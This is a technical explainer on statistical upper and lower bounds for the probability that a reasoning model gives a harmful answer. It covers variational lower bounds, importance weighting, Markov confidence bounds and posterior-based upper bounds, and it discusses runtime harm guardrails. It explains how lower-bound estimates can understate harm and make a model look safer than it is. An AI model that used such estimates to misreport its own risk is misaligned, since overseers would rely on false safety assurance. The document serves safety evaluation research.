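# Upper and lower bounds on the probability that a reasoning model gives a harmful answer

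## What has to be bounded, and from which side

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought or chain, before it answers. Developers often hide the chain and show the user only the answer. The model samples both the chain and the answer at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal the first time and dangerous instructions the second. Someone deciding whether to release the model therefore wants to know the probability of a harmful answer.

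Nobody can calculate this probability exactly for a model of realistic size, but researchers can bound it. The probability is at most its upper bound and at least its lower bound. Variational estimators, the standard tools for sums of this kind, give lower bounds, but a safety claim usually needs an upper bound.

### How a reasoning model arrives at an answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The software then draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For example, a text of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.36.

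Call the prompt x, the chain c and the answer a, and let π stand for the model's probabilities. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, describe the process as two draws: first a chain from π(c|x), then an answer from π(a|x,c). Anyone who can read the model's token probabilities can get both numbers for a given chain and answer with a forward pass, a single run of the network over text that already exists. But the user receives the answer whichever chain came before it, so its probability adds up all the routes:

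π(a|x) = Σ_c π(c|x) · π(a|x,c)

The probability that a model gives a harmful answer after reasoning differs from the probability that it gives the same answer without a chain of thought, as *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) points out. An evaluator who turns reasoning off to save time measures the second probability.

Each term of the sum is easy to compute, but there are far too many terms to add up. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible chains of 1,000 tokens, and real chains are often longer. The lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025) lists exact probabilities as a major advantage of models that generate token by token over models with hidden variables, which require an intractable sum. A reasoning model is both kinds of model. It generates token by token, so computing the exact probability of a chain and answer together takes little compute,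 but the probability of the answer alone requires a sum over the chains, because the chain is a hidden variable.

No efficient algorithm is known for computing the total over all chains in general. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) shows why, using an artificial model that writes m random bits, which serve as true-or-false values for the m variables of a logical formula. If the values satisfy the formula, the text ends there; otherwise it continues for one more token. Each token probability is simple to compute, but the total probability of the texts that end after m bits equals the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2^m. Computing that total for any such formula would therefore amount to counting its solutions, a #P-hard problem with no known efficient method. The argument also holds if the bits go into the chain and the answer reports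 whether the formula is satisfied. Pachet and Roy extend their result to texts with a fixed beginning, a fixed end and a missing middle, which correspond to the prompt, the answer and the unknown chain.

The theorem concerns exact computation in the worst case, so it doesn't rule out estimates. In the artificial model, 2,500 random draws would give the share of satisfying assignments to within about two percentage points. That is precise enough if the share is 30%, but not if it is one in a million, and harmful answers from a well-trained model are more like the second case.

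### One harmful answer, or any harmful answer

"The probability of a harmful answer" can mean two things. The first is the probability of one specific text, such as a working exploit or a secret the model should keep. The evaluator needs likelihoods to measure this, because even extensive sampling will almost never produce the same long answer twice. No one has to judge harmfulness during the evaluation, because that was decided when the text was chosen. But the same exploit with one variable renamed is a different text, so a tiny probability for that exact version is very weak evidence about the danger.

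The second meaning, and the one that matters for most safety claims, is the probability that the model gives a harmful answer in any wording. This requires a judge, a procedure that labels an output harmful or harmless. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) let the judge be anything that returns a label, such as a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) express the same idea as a set of unsafe outputs. They define a model's risk as the total probability of the outputs in that set, and their theorem holds for every such set, including sets that no one can write down.

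With a judge in place, two definitions carry the rest of the argument. The conditional harm probability h(c) is the probability of a harmful answer once the chain c is on the page. The harm probability p is the average of h(c) over the chains that the model might write:

p = Σ_c π(c|x) · h(c)

For a distribution of prompts, p also averages over the prompts. It depends on the sampling settings as well as the model. Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model on one prompt at two temperatures (the temperature sets how often the model draws unlikely tokens) and saw no harmful outputs at 0.7 and four at 1.0.

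h(c) is itself a sum, over all harmful answers, and so it is rarely available exactly either. It is much easier to get at than p, though. An evaluator who can hold the chain fixed can draw as many answers from it as the budget allows, and if the answer is a single token, such as "approve" or "reject", the model's own probabilities supply h(c) directly. None of this works halfway through a chain. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) tracks how the distribution of the final answer shifts as the chain grows, and at every point before the end that distribution still contains a sum over all the ways in which the reasoning might continue.

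### A model with two chains

A toy case makes the methods comparable. Suppose that a model, given some dangerous prompt, can write only two kinds of chain. In 99.9% of cases it writes a chain that leads to a refusal almost without fail, with h(c) = 0.000001. In the remaining 0.1% it writes a chain that argues its way towards helping, and then h(c) = 0.5. To keep the example usable for likelihood methods, suppose also that there is only one harmful answer, so that the probability of the named answer and the probability of any harmful answer coincide. Then

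p = 0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.5 ≈ 0.000501

or about one harmful answer in 2,000. Out of a million answers one would expect 501 harmful ones. Five hundred of them come from the rare chain and one from the common chain. Someone who reads a hundred of this model's chains will most likely see a hundred good ones, and will have seen nothing of the part that produces 99.8% of the harm.

### What each side can establish

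An upper bound supports the claim that harm is at most this likely. In the two-chain example, 0.001 is a correct upper bound, so the model passes for a regulator who tolerates one harmful answer in a thousand. A lower bound supports the claim that harm is at least this likely. In the same example, 0.0001 is a correct lower bound, so the model fails for a stricter regulator who tolerates one in a hundred thousand. A lower bound cannot show that a model passes, because "p is at least 0.0001" would still be true if p were 0.9, and an upper bound cannot show that a model fails, because p might be far below it.

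Zero is always a valid lower bound on p and one is always a valid upper bound, so the hard part is finding valid bounds that are close to p.

Upper bounds are needed for proposals to let an AI system act only when its probability of doing harm is provably below a limit. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, point out that no one can test a system on every possible query and output, so tests that find no harm don't guarantee safety. They propose a guardrail that computes, at the moment of use, an upper bound on the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and rejects the action if the bound exceeds a threshold. They compare the problem to a committee of equally credible experts, one of whom has the correct theory of the world, though nobody knows which. A majority vote may go against that expert, but the highest harm probability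 that any member predicts is always at least as high as the correct expert's. Experts are not in fact equally credible, so the guardrail consults only theories that remain plausible given the data. In a simulated gambling task where too high a reward blew up the machine, the most cautious settings of the guardrail rejected nearly every action. Few runs ended in an explosion, but the agent earned little because the upper bound was far above the true probability of harm.

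The difficulty in that proposal is that the true theory of the world is unknown. For the probability that a reasoning model gives a harmful answer to a given prompt, the weights determine the true distribution, but we can't sum over it. The final decision has the same form in both cases, and both need an estimate of the probability of harm that isn't too low. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a later design, which withholds an output when the system predicts that releasing it would raise the odds of harm too far above those of staying silent. The paper's theorem bounds a different quantity, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor.

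The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) derives one threshold from decision theory: if releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, release makes sense only when the odds that the model is unsafe are 1 to 100 or lower.

### Estimate, average, confidence, certainty

Two evaluators can both report "0.001" for the same model and mean different things. The weakest reading is a point estimate, a best guess that may be too high or too low by an unstated amount. Nazeri and colleagues argue that earlier work on rare harmful outputs offers estimates of this kind, with no guarantee of accuracy.

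A bound in expectation holds for the average of a procedure over many runs, but not necessarily for any single run. Take a procedure that returns 0 in 999 runs out of 1,000 and returns 1 in the other. Its average is 0.001, so it is a valid upper bound in expectation for the two-chain example, yet a person who runs it once will almost certainly get 0. Real guarantees of this type are less extreme but have the same limitation. *CORA* (2026) presents a safeguard for agents that operate phone apps. The user sets a limit on the rate of harmful actions, such as 1%, and the system uses a set of labelled past actions to choose how cautious to be. If new actions resemble the labelled ones in the statistical sense that the method requires, the expected rate of harmful actions that the system carries out is at most 1%. This expectation also averages over which labelled actions went into the set, so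 an unlucky set can leave a particular user with a rate above the limit.

An evaluator computes a confidence bound from a single run by drawing samples and following a fixed procedure. The procedure gives a wrong bound in at most a stated share of runs, commonly 5%. Bounds computed from a count of harmful answers are of this kind. The 5% limits how often the procedure fails across runs; it is not the chance that the model is dangerous. The evaluator can't tell whether a particular run gave a wrong bound.

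If the computation is correct, p lies on the stated side of a sound bound, regardless of sampling luck. Nazeri and colleagues obtain sound lower bounds for large current models. Sound upper bounds much below one are harder to obtain because someone has to account for nearly all of the probability in the sum over chains, including the chains that no one has looked at.

### What the evaluator can see

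Which of these statements someone can establish depends on their access to the model. An outsider with an ordinary account can send prompts, collect answers, and count how many a judge labels harmful. They don't need to see the reasoning chains, because the model samples a chain with the correct probability each time it produces an answer.

An evaluator who can read likelihoods can detect harm that isn't visible in the output. Kalai and colleagues give an example with three innocuous-looking images, one of which secretly encodes a credit card number. No judge can pick it out by looking, but the model that encoded the number assigns that image a far higher probability than the other models do. Their method requires sampling from each model and evaluating the probability of any candidate output, which for ordinary language models is the product of the token probabilities. For a reasoning model,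 this product is the probability of a chain and an answer together. If the provider reveals token probabilities for the answer but hides the chain, the evaluator has one value of π(a|x,c) for an unseen c and no way to weight it.

The fullest access includes the model's weights and activations (the intermediate numbers that the network computes on its way to the next token). Nazeri and colleagues use these to find a direction in the activations associated with harmful responses, then steer generation in that direction to find harmful outputs sooner. The bound is valid even if the direction is inaccurate, because the direction only affects which outputs the search finds. The bound is calculated from the exact probabilities of the harmful outputs under the unaltered model.

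## Why variational estimates fall below the true probability

The harm probability p is an average of h(c) over chains, so an evaluator can estimate it by sampling chains from the model and averaging their values of h(c). This estimate is too high in some runs and too low in others, but its expected value is p. Variational methods estimate log p instead, and taking the logarithm makes the estimate too low on average.

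This section uses logarithms because the probability of a long answer is a product of hundreds of token probabilities and can be as small as 10^-200, while its logarithm is a sum of ordinary numbers. Language models also learn by maximising log-probabilities. The logarithms are natural and measured in nats, so a difference of one nat is a factor of about 2.72 in probability, and a difference of three nats is a factor of about 20.

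### Jensen's inequality

Suppose a model writes one of two equally likely chains of thought, and a certain answer follows the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1. The probability of the answer is the average, 0.5. Averaging the logarithms of the two probabilities and exponentiating the result gives 0.3, the square root of 0.9 × 0.1. This is lower because the logarithm falls steeply near zero, so the small value pulls the average down more than the large value pulls it up. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is always at least as large as the average of the logarithms, and the two are equal only when all the values are the same.

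For a reasoning model with prompt x, chain c and answer a, this gives

log π(a|x) = log E[π(a|x,c)] ≥ E[log π(a|x,c)]

where E is the average over chains that the model writes. To estimate the right-hand side, draw a chain, read off the log-probability of the answer after it, and repeat. Tang and colleagues call this quantity Jensen's evidence lower bound. It equals the true log-probability if every chain makes the answer equally likely. A model that refuses after nearly all chains and complies after a few is very far from meeting that condition.

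In the two-chain example, the average of the logarithms is

0.999 × log(0.000001) + 0.001 × log(0.5) ≈ −13.80

which converts back to a probability of about 0.000001. The true value is 0.000501, so the bound is some 500 times too low. The rare chain, the source of nearly all the harm, contributes only −0.0007 to the total of −13.80.

### The proposal and the gap

The bound is so low because the model seldom writes the chains that matter. An evaluator can draw chains from somewhere else, such as a second model that has seen the harmful answer and writes chains that might lead to it. Call this second distribution the proposal, q(c|x,a). Each chain then needs a weight to correct for having come from the wrong distribution:

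w(c) = π(c|x) · π(a|x,c) / q(c|x,a)

If the proposal can write every chain that leads to the answer, the average of w(c) over its chains is exactly π(a|x), because q cancels out of the sum. Jensen's inequality then gives the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

log π(a|x) ≥ E_q[log w(c)] = ELBO

When the proposal is the model itself, π(c|x) and q cancel and the ELBO reduces to the simpler bound above.

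The size of the gap has an exact formula. Let π(c|x,a) be the posterior, the distribution of chains among those occasions when the model ends up giving answer a. Then

log π(a|x) − ELBO = KL(q(c|x,a) ‖ π(c|x,a))

The right-hand side is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is the average, over draws from the first distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the first and the second assign to the draw. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For a sense of scale, Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, asked a language model for a random whole number between 0 and 100. Its choices were far from uniform, with a divergence of 3.37 from the uniform distribution. After they trained the model to match that distribution,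 the divergence was below 0.0001.

In the two-chain example, the posterior puts 99.8% on the rare chain because that chain accounts for 99.8% of the harmful answers, while the model samples it only 0.1% of the time. The divergence between the two distributions is 6.2 nats, which accounts for the entire shortfall, a factor of about 500. A proposal that samples each kind of chain half the time gives a one-sample bound of about 0.000045, which is still 11 times too low. A proposal equal to the posterior would give exactly p from a single chain, because every weight would be the same. But the formula for the posterior has π(a|x) in its denominator, so writing it down requires already knowing the probability being estimated.

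Hu and colleagues therefore trained a language model to approximate the posterior over chains given the answer. Their method rewards a chain in proportion to the joint probability of the chain and the answer, which is easy to compute, and at convergence the model samples from the posterior. They aimed to improve reasoning rather than to compute a bound. On integer arithmetic with 50 worked examples, their method outperformed ordinary supervised training and a standard reinforcement learning method by 63%.

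Such training can go wrong. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, tried a related method in which a second model, the guide, was given the correct answer and trained to write chains leading to it. In some runs the chains became empty. In others the guide imitated the original model until the last lines, then inserted the correct answer regardless of the preceding reasoning. In one such run the guide's distribution diverged from the model's by 0.61 nats before the final-answer section and by 42.5 nats within it.

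The ELBO can also be written as the average log-probability of the answer minus the divergence between the proposal and the model's own distribution of chains. The first term is never above zero, so if the divergence averages 43 nats, the ELBO averages −43 nats or lower. That corresponds to a probability of about 2 × 10^-19, even for answers that the model gives half the time. An evaluator who built a proposal by showing a model the harmful answer could get the same result and mistake it for evidence that the model almost never gives that answer.

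### Averaging more chains

The bound also improves if the evaluator draws several chains and averages their weights before taking the logarithm:

L_n = E[log((w(c_1) + … + w(c_n)) / n)]

*Importance Weighted Autoencoders* (Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov, 2015) introduced this bound for image models. It proved that the bound never gets looser as n grows, and that it converges to the true log-probability if the weights have an upper limit. The weights meet this condition when the chains come from the model itself, because each weight is then π(a|x,c), which can't exceed one.

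*Importance Weighting and Variational Inference* (2018) explains the improvement by splitting the true log-probability into the bound and a remainder. The remainder is the average of log(p/R), where p is the true probability and R is the estimate from one run. It is small when R is nearly the same in every run. Averaging over more chains reduces the remainder because it makes very small values of R less common, and log(p/R) is largest for those values.

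For the two-chain example, with all chains drawn from the model itself, the figures are:

| Chains per run | Bound in expectation | Runs that meet no dangerous chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 0.0000023 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.000064 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.00047 | 0.005% |

The bound barely changes until a run has enough chains to include a dangerous one. At 1,000 chains, a run contains one dangerous chain on average, but 37% of runs contain none, and these lower the bound to about an eighth of the true value. At 10,000 chains, the bound is only 5% too low. If the dangerous chain were a hundred times rarer, the evaluator would need about a hundred times as many chains for the same accuracy.

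A good proposal reduces the number of chains needed. Burda and colleagues suggest that a proposal may be adequate even if only 20% of its samples fall where the posterior is high. In the two-chain example, 20 chains drawn from such a proposal would all miss the dangerous chain about 1% of the time.

### Raising the probability of a correct answer

These methods were first applied to reasoning models as a way to train them. Developers have many questions with known answers but few good worked solutions, so they can treat the chain as a hidden variable and train the model to make the correct answer more probable, averaged over the chains that might lead to it. Phan and colleagues did this in 2023 with a method called TRICE. Because variational inference is difficult with discrete hidden variables such as text, they used a sampling method that keeps one successful chain per question in memory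 and replaces it whenever the model finds a new one. On 27 difficult reasoning tasks, TRICE averaged 72.8%, against 62.0% for an earlier method that also trained on the model's own successful chains. On a set of school mathematics problems it reached 74.7%, but a simpler scheme of sampling several chains and keeping the correct ones reached 77.9%.

A lower bound is suitable for training a model to give the correct answer. If training raises the ELBO of that answer to log 0.6, the model gives it at least 60% of the time, however loose the bound is. *Flow Matching Policy Gradients* (2025), which studies a different class of models, explains why raising the ELBO helps. The ELBO is the log-probability minus a divergence, so raising it must raise the probability, shrink the divergence, or do both. A higher probability is the goal, and a smaller divergence makes the bound more accurate for the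 next round of training.

Tang and colleagues built their training method, JEPO, on the simplest version of the bound, which uses the model as its own proposal, so they didn't need to train a second model. JEPO rewards a chain by how probable the reference answer is after it, and also trains the model directly on that answer. They compared the one-sample and multi-sample bounds on competition mathematics problems with an 8-billion-parameter model, drawing four chains per question for each. The multi-sample version learned noticeably better. On held-out problems, it matched reinforcement learning that used an automatic answer checker, which JEPO did not have. Raising the number of chains from one to eight improved training further. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the multi-sample version reached about 70% on the test set, modestly ahead of reinforcement learning.

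JEPO was more useful when answers could not be checked automatically. On a second collection of mathematics problems, where an automatic checker could not verify at least 40% of the answers, JEPO outperformed reinforcement learning when a language model helped grade the results, but improved more slowly when the checker alone graded them. On written proofs, JEPO made the reference proofs more probable than ordinary supervised training did. With the multi-sample bound, the training signal becomes noisier as the number of chains grows.

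*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* instead uses a separate proposal model, which receives the question with a correct answer as a hint and writes eight chains for each question. Training then gives more weight to chains that lead to correct answers and that the original model would plausibly have written. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 55.7% on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 51.4% for a model trained on the same data in the ordinary way. Without the hint, the score fell to 48.2%, which suggests that a better proposal accounts for much of the gain. The advantage was smaller for a 32-billion-parameter model, at 72.0% against 70.3%.

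One shortcut in the training code would be dangerous in a safety evaluation. The ratio π(c|x)/q(c|x,a) is a product over thousands of tokens and varies greatly from chain to chain, so the code replaces it with its geometric mean per token. For a chain of 1,000 tokens with a true ratio of e^-40, or about 4 × 10^-18, the replacement is e^-0.04, or about 0.96. This makes training more stable, and training uses the weights only to decide how much each chain counts relative to the others. But the average of the altered weights no longer estimates the probability of the answer, so its logarithm need not be a lower bound on the log-probability.

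### Lowering the probability of a harmful answer

An ELBO corresponding to a probability of one in a million does not show that a model is safe, because the ELBO is a lower bound and the true probability of the harmful answer may be much higher. The model in the two-chain example has a one-sample bound of −13.80 nats, and a model with h(c) = 0.000001 after every chain has one of −13.82 nats. These values are too close to distinguish in any practical evaluation, yet the first model is 500 times as likely to give the harmful answer.

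Repeating the measurement offers little protection against underestimation. Burda and colleagues point out that the logarithm of an averaged weight doesn't have the high variance of importance weights. This helps in training, but it also means that the runs can agree with each other and all be wrong. In the two-chain example with 100 chains per run, nine runs in ten return 0.000001 because none of them sampled the dangerous chain.

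Habits from capability research make this mistake easier. Tang and colleagues followed common practice and scored their models on test data with a four-chain lower bound in place of the true log-probability. This understates how well a model has learned the correct answer, so the error weakens the developer's own claim. If the same calculation is used to estimate the probability of a harmful answer, the error favours the developer because it makes the model look safer than it is.

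A developer might also try to make a model safer by training to lower the ELBO of a harmful answer. The ELBO can fall because the probability has fallen or because the gap between them has widened, and the training objective does not distinguish the two. In the two-chain example, suppose that training reduces h(c) after the common chain from 10^-6 to 10^-12 and leaves h(c) after the rare chain unchanged. The one-sample bound falls by a factor of about a million, but the harm probability only falls from 0.000501 to 0.000500. If h(c) after the rare chain also rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the bound would still fall by about the same factor, while the true probability of harm would rise by 80%. A gradient method is likely to act mainly on the common chain, because it supplies 99.9% of the samples.

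Wang, Rashidinejad and colleagues (2025), in *SPG*, identified this problem in diffusion language models, which start from a fully masked text and fill in the tokens over many steps. The probability of a text under such a model is again a sum over hidden intermediate states, and developers had used the ELBO in its place. Reinforcement learning also has to make bad answers less likely, and lowering a lower bound on an answer's probability doesn't guarantee that the probability itself falls. Wang and colleagues therefore raised a lower bound for good answers and lowered an upper bound for bad ones. Compared with the best earlier methods, accuracy rose by 18.4% on a number puzzle and 27.0% on Sudoku, but by only 3.6% and 2.6% on two sets of mathematics problems. Some of the improvement may come from a change in how the method masks text during training. The experiments concern wrong answers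 rather than harmful ones, but the argument about the direction of the bound applies to both.

The ELBO of a harmful text also covers only that exact wording, not paraphrases. An evaluator can add up the probabilities of known harmful texts to get a valid lower bound on the probability that the model gives any harmful answer, but the sum omits harmful texts that aren't on the list. Suppose the harmful answer in the two-chain example had 1,000 equally likely wordings and the evaluator knew ten of them. Even with no error from the chains, the sum would be about 0.000005, a hundredth of the true probability.

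Tang and colleagues faced this problem with correct answers, many of which can be written in several equivalent ways. Computing the probability of the whole set requires listing every member, which takes a lot of computation when it is possible at all. They also found that training can affect the set and its best-known member differently. Reinforcement learning raised the share of answers that the checker accepted without improving the reference answer's score. That score was the four-chain bound, so it doesn't show exactly what happened to the probability. Safety training could produce the opposite pattern, in which the harmful text on the evaluator's list becomes much less probable but the model expresses the same content in other words.

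The alternative to a list is to sample answers after each chain and have a judge count the harmful ones. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* compares the two approaches for correct answers. The first picks answers at random from the full set of correct ones and scales up their probabilities, and the second counts how many sampled answers are correct. Counting usually has the smaller worst-case error when there are many acceptable wordings. The first approach is hardly usable for harm, because nobody can draw at random from the set of all harmful answers. But counting causes a problem when we take logarithms. If ten answers sampled after a chain are all harmless, the estimate of h(c) is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, whereas the plain average of the estimates stays finite.

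### What one run can establish

All of these bounds hold only in expectation, so the estimate from a single run can exceed the true value. In the two-chain example with 1,000 chains, 37% of runs contain no dangerous chain and return 0.000001. Another 37% contain exactly one and return 0.000501, the true value. The remaining 26% contain two or more and return 0.001 or higher, so an evaluator who reported one of these results as a lower bound would be wrong.

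Markov's inequality turns a single run into a lower bound with a known error rate. If a group of numbers has an average of 1 and none is negative, at most a twentieth of them can be 20 or more, since otherwise those alone would push the average above 1. The same holds for an estimate Z that is never negative and has mean p:

Pr(Z ≥ p/δ) ≤ δ

Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, Z is below p/δ, which means that p is above δ × Z. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, so the evaluator divides the estimate by 20. The lower confidence bound is 0.000025 for a run of 1,000 chains with one dangerous chain, and 0.00000005 for a run with none. The second bound is correct but too low to be useful.

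The estimate is unlikely to be far above the true probability, even if the evaluator doesn't know how variable it is or whether the proposal is any good. This holds whether the weights are importance weights, h(c) itself, or a judge's count of harmful answers. *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (2015) states the result for logarithms: the chance that the log of the estimate exceeds the log of the true value by more than b nats is below e^-b, which is about 5% for three nats. *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo* (2016) combines this result with Jensen's inequality to define a "stochastic lower bound", an estimator that is too low on average and rarely much too high.

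The estimate has to be unbiased, and the per-token shortcut described above is biased. Evaluators also have to report the run they planned. Someone who makes ten runs and publishes the highest result may be wrong up to 50% of the time instead of 5%.

This bound assumes so little that it is often far too cautious. For the 95% bound to fail in the two-chain example, a run of 1,000 chains would have to contain more than 20 dangerous ones when the expected number is one, which essentially never happens. *Studies in Lower Bounding Probabilities of Evidence using the Markov Inequality* (2012) proposes less cautious bounds that use the individual weights rather than only their average. One of them multiplies the first i weights together, divides by 20 for 95% confidence, takes the i-th root, and keeps the highest value reached at any point in the run. The penalty shrinks as i grows, since the i-th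 root of 20 approaches 1. But the i-th root of a product of weights is their geometric mean, which over a long run settles at the one-sample ELBO, again 0.000001 in the two-chain example. A second version sorts the weights and starts with the largest, with an extra penalty for having chosen them, so a dangerous chain still affects the result. For a run of 1,000 chains that contains one dangerous chain, it gives 0.000025, no better than dividing the average by 20.

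None of this yields an upper bound. Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative estimate can be far too high, because too many very large values would raise the average above p. It doesn't limit how often the estimate can be far too low, since a few large values can make up for many small ones. *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* gives likelihood weighting as an extreme case. This method draws the hidden variables from the model and averages the resulting probabilities, just as an evaluator might sample chains and average h(c). Its estimates are unbiased, but for a model with many hidden variables they are extremely unlikely to be accurate.

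Multiplying the estimate by a safety factor doesn't guarantee an upper bound. In the 37% of runs that return 0.000001, a factor of 20 gives 0.00002, which is still 25 times too low. A factor of 501 would be enough for this model, but only someone who already knew p could choose it. If h(c) after the common chain were 10^-12, the same runs would return 10^-12, and the factor would have to be 500 million. An upper bound requires information about the chains that the run did not draw, such as a limit on how much any one of them can add to the total.

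## Can likelihoods give an upper bound?

Several formulas built from likelihoods are never below the harm probability p. But each is an average over every chain the model could write, so an evaluator has to estimate it from a sample, and the estimate can fall below p.

### Bounding the harmless answers from below

Every answer is either harmful or harmless, so a model that gives a harmless answer at least 99% of the time gives a harmful one at most 1% of the time. Jensen's inequality makes estimates of a probability too low, which helps if the probability in question is that of a harmless answer:

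log(1 − p) = log E[1 − h(c)] ≥ E[log(1 − h(c))]

p ≤ 1 − exp(E[log(1 − h(c))])

In the two-chain example, the average of the logarithms is

0.999 × log(0.999999) + 0.001 × log(0.5) ≈ −0.000694

so p is at most 0.00069. The true value is 0.000501. The same inequality applied to the harmful answer gave a lower bound 500 times too low, yet here it is off by a factor of only 1.4. The logarithm is steep near zero but almost straight near one, and 1 − h(c) is close to one for nearly every chain. Where the curve is almost straight, averaging before or after taking the logarithm makes little difference.

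An evaluator who doesn't know the two kinds of chain has to estimate the average from a sample. The resulting figure is always at least as large as the plain average of h(c) over the same chains, so it is an upper bound in expectation. In the two-chain example, though, 37% of 1,000-chain runs miss the dangerous chain and still return 0.000001. The safety margin that the logarithm adds depends on the sampled chains, so it is almost zero when they are all good.

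Markov's inequality, which earlier gave a lower confidence bound on p from a single run, gives only a weak upper bound. Dividing an estimate of the harmless probability by 20 gives a 95% lower bound on that probability. The estimate is close to 1, so this lower bound is about 0.05, and the upper bound on p is about 0.95.

The bound also becomes much looser when a chain makes harm nearly certain. If h(c) after the rare chain rose from 0.5 to 0.999, p would double to 0.001, but the bound would rise tenfold to 0.0069. If h(c) were exactly 1 after some chain, log(1 − h(c)) would be minus infinity and the bound would be 1, however rare that chain was. Estimating h(c) with a judge can cause the same problem. If h(c) is 0.5 and an evaluator samples ten answers after the chain, all ten will be harmful about once in a thousand tries, and both the estimate of h(c) and the bound will then be 1.

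A proposal that gives the worst chains zero probability avoids the infinity. The formula then counts the missing chains as always leading to harm. Leaving out the rare chain in the two-chain example gives an upper bound of 0.001001, only twice the true value. But to calculate this bound, the evaluator has to know that the remaining chains make up 99.9% of the distribution, which requires another sum over more chains than anyone can list.

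### Starting from a chain that led to harm

The ELBO averages the logarithm of the weight w(c) over chains from a proposal q. Averaging the same logarithm over chains from the posterior, meaning chains that did end in the harmful answer, gives an upper bound:

E_posterior[log w(c)] = log p + KL(posterior ‖ q) ≥ log p

When the model is its own proposal, each weight is h(c). In the two-chain example, 99.8% of the posterior chains are dangerous, with h(c) = 0.5, so the upper bound is 0.49. This is nearly a thousand times too high, because it mostly reflects how likely harm is once the reasoning has gone wrong and barely reflects how rarely the reasoning goes wrong. A proposal that puts half its probability on the dangerous chain accounts for this rarity, and the bound falls to 0.00099.

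An upper bound has to account for chains that nobody has looked at. *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* describes an exact posterior sample as a hint that makes this easier.

The simplest way to use the hint is the harmonic mean estimator, which averages 1/h(c) over posterior chains and inverts the result. The expected value of this average is exactly 1/p, but nearly all of it comes from chains the posterior seldom produces. In the two-chain example, 82% of runs with 100 posterior chains contain only dangerous ones, and these runs give an estimate of 0.5 for p.

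The paper's remedy is to move between the model's own distribution and the posterior in many small steps. The forward method starts from the model's distribution and gives estimates of log p that are too low on average. The backward method starts from an exact posterior sample and gives estimates that are too high on average. If the two estimates agree to within about a nat, the true value is very unlikely to be more than a few nats from them.

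Unlike the estimates in the last section, the backward estimate has a reciprocal that is never negative and has mean 1/p. Markov's inequality therefore limits how often the estimate can be far too low, and an evaluator can multiply the estimate by 20 to get a 95% upper confidence bound on p.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues adapted the idea to language models in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024). Sequential Monte Carlo generates K texts in parallel. After each token, it weights every unfinished text, copies those with high weights and drops those with low ones. The weights come from "twist functions", which are learned estimates of how likely an unfinished text is to end in the outcome of interest. The final step uses the true outcome, so the estimate of p is unbiased even if the twist functions are poor. The expected logarithm of that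 estimate is a lower bound on log p.

For the upper bound, Zhao and colleagues place one exact posterior sample among the K texts. The algorithm must keep this text through every round of copying, but it treats the other K − 1 as before. The expected logarithm of the estimate is then at least log p. Both bounds converge to log p as K grows.

The method also works without the copying step. One chain then comes from the posterior, the others come from the proposal, and the evaluator averages all the weights. For the two-chain example, with the model as its own proposal, the bounds in expectation are:

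| Chains per run | Lower bound | Upper bound with one posterior chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.0000023 | 0.0053 |
| 1,000 | 0.000064 | 0.00088 |
| 10,000 | 0.00047 | 0.00053 |

With 1,000 chains, the upper bound is already within a factor of two of the true probability, while the lower bound is still eight times too low. The posterior chain guarantees that every run contains an example of what the evaluator is looking for, except in the 0.2% of cases where the harmful answer followed a common chain.

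### Toxic stories and missing middles

Zhao and colleagues tested their bounds on a small model that writes children's stories. They gave it the opening "Once upon a time, there was a" and bounded the total probability of continuations that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. The model doesn't reason before it writes, but this total is still a probability of harm, as judged by the classifier. To get exact posterior samples, they used rejection sampling, which means generating stories until one passes that threshold. This could take hundreds of thousands of stories.

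When they sampled from the model itself and averaged the weights, the samples for the lower bound generally included no qualifying story. Adding the copying step with learned twist functions eventually brought the lower and upper bounds together. When they also used the twist functions to choose the tokens, the bounds came together with orders of magnitude fewer texts, and the copying step no longer made a difference.

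A second toxicity experiment used the classifier's probability instead of a cut-off and measured the divergence from the posterior to several trained proposals. This divergence equals the gap in the one-sample upper bound. It was 1.07 nats for the proposal trained with the paper's own method, which makes the upper bound about three times too high, and 1.32 nats for one trained with a standard reinforcement learning method, which makes the bound nearly four times too high.

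Another of their experiments is closer to a reasoning model. The program gets the end of a text and has to fill in the part before it, just as an evaluator looks for the chain between a prompt and a known answer. The missing part was 15 tokens long and the ending was 10. Averaged over 2,000 endings, the best proposal was 4.90 nats from the posterior, which corresponds to a one-sample upper bound about 130 times too high. The reinforcement learning proposal was 14.07 nats away, which makes the bound more than a million times too high. More samples would narrow these gaps, but a chain of thought can be thousands of tokens long.

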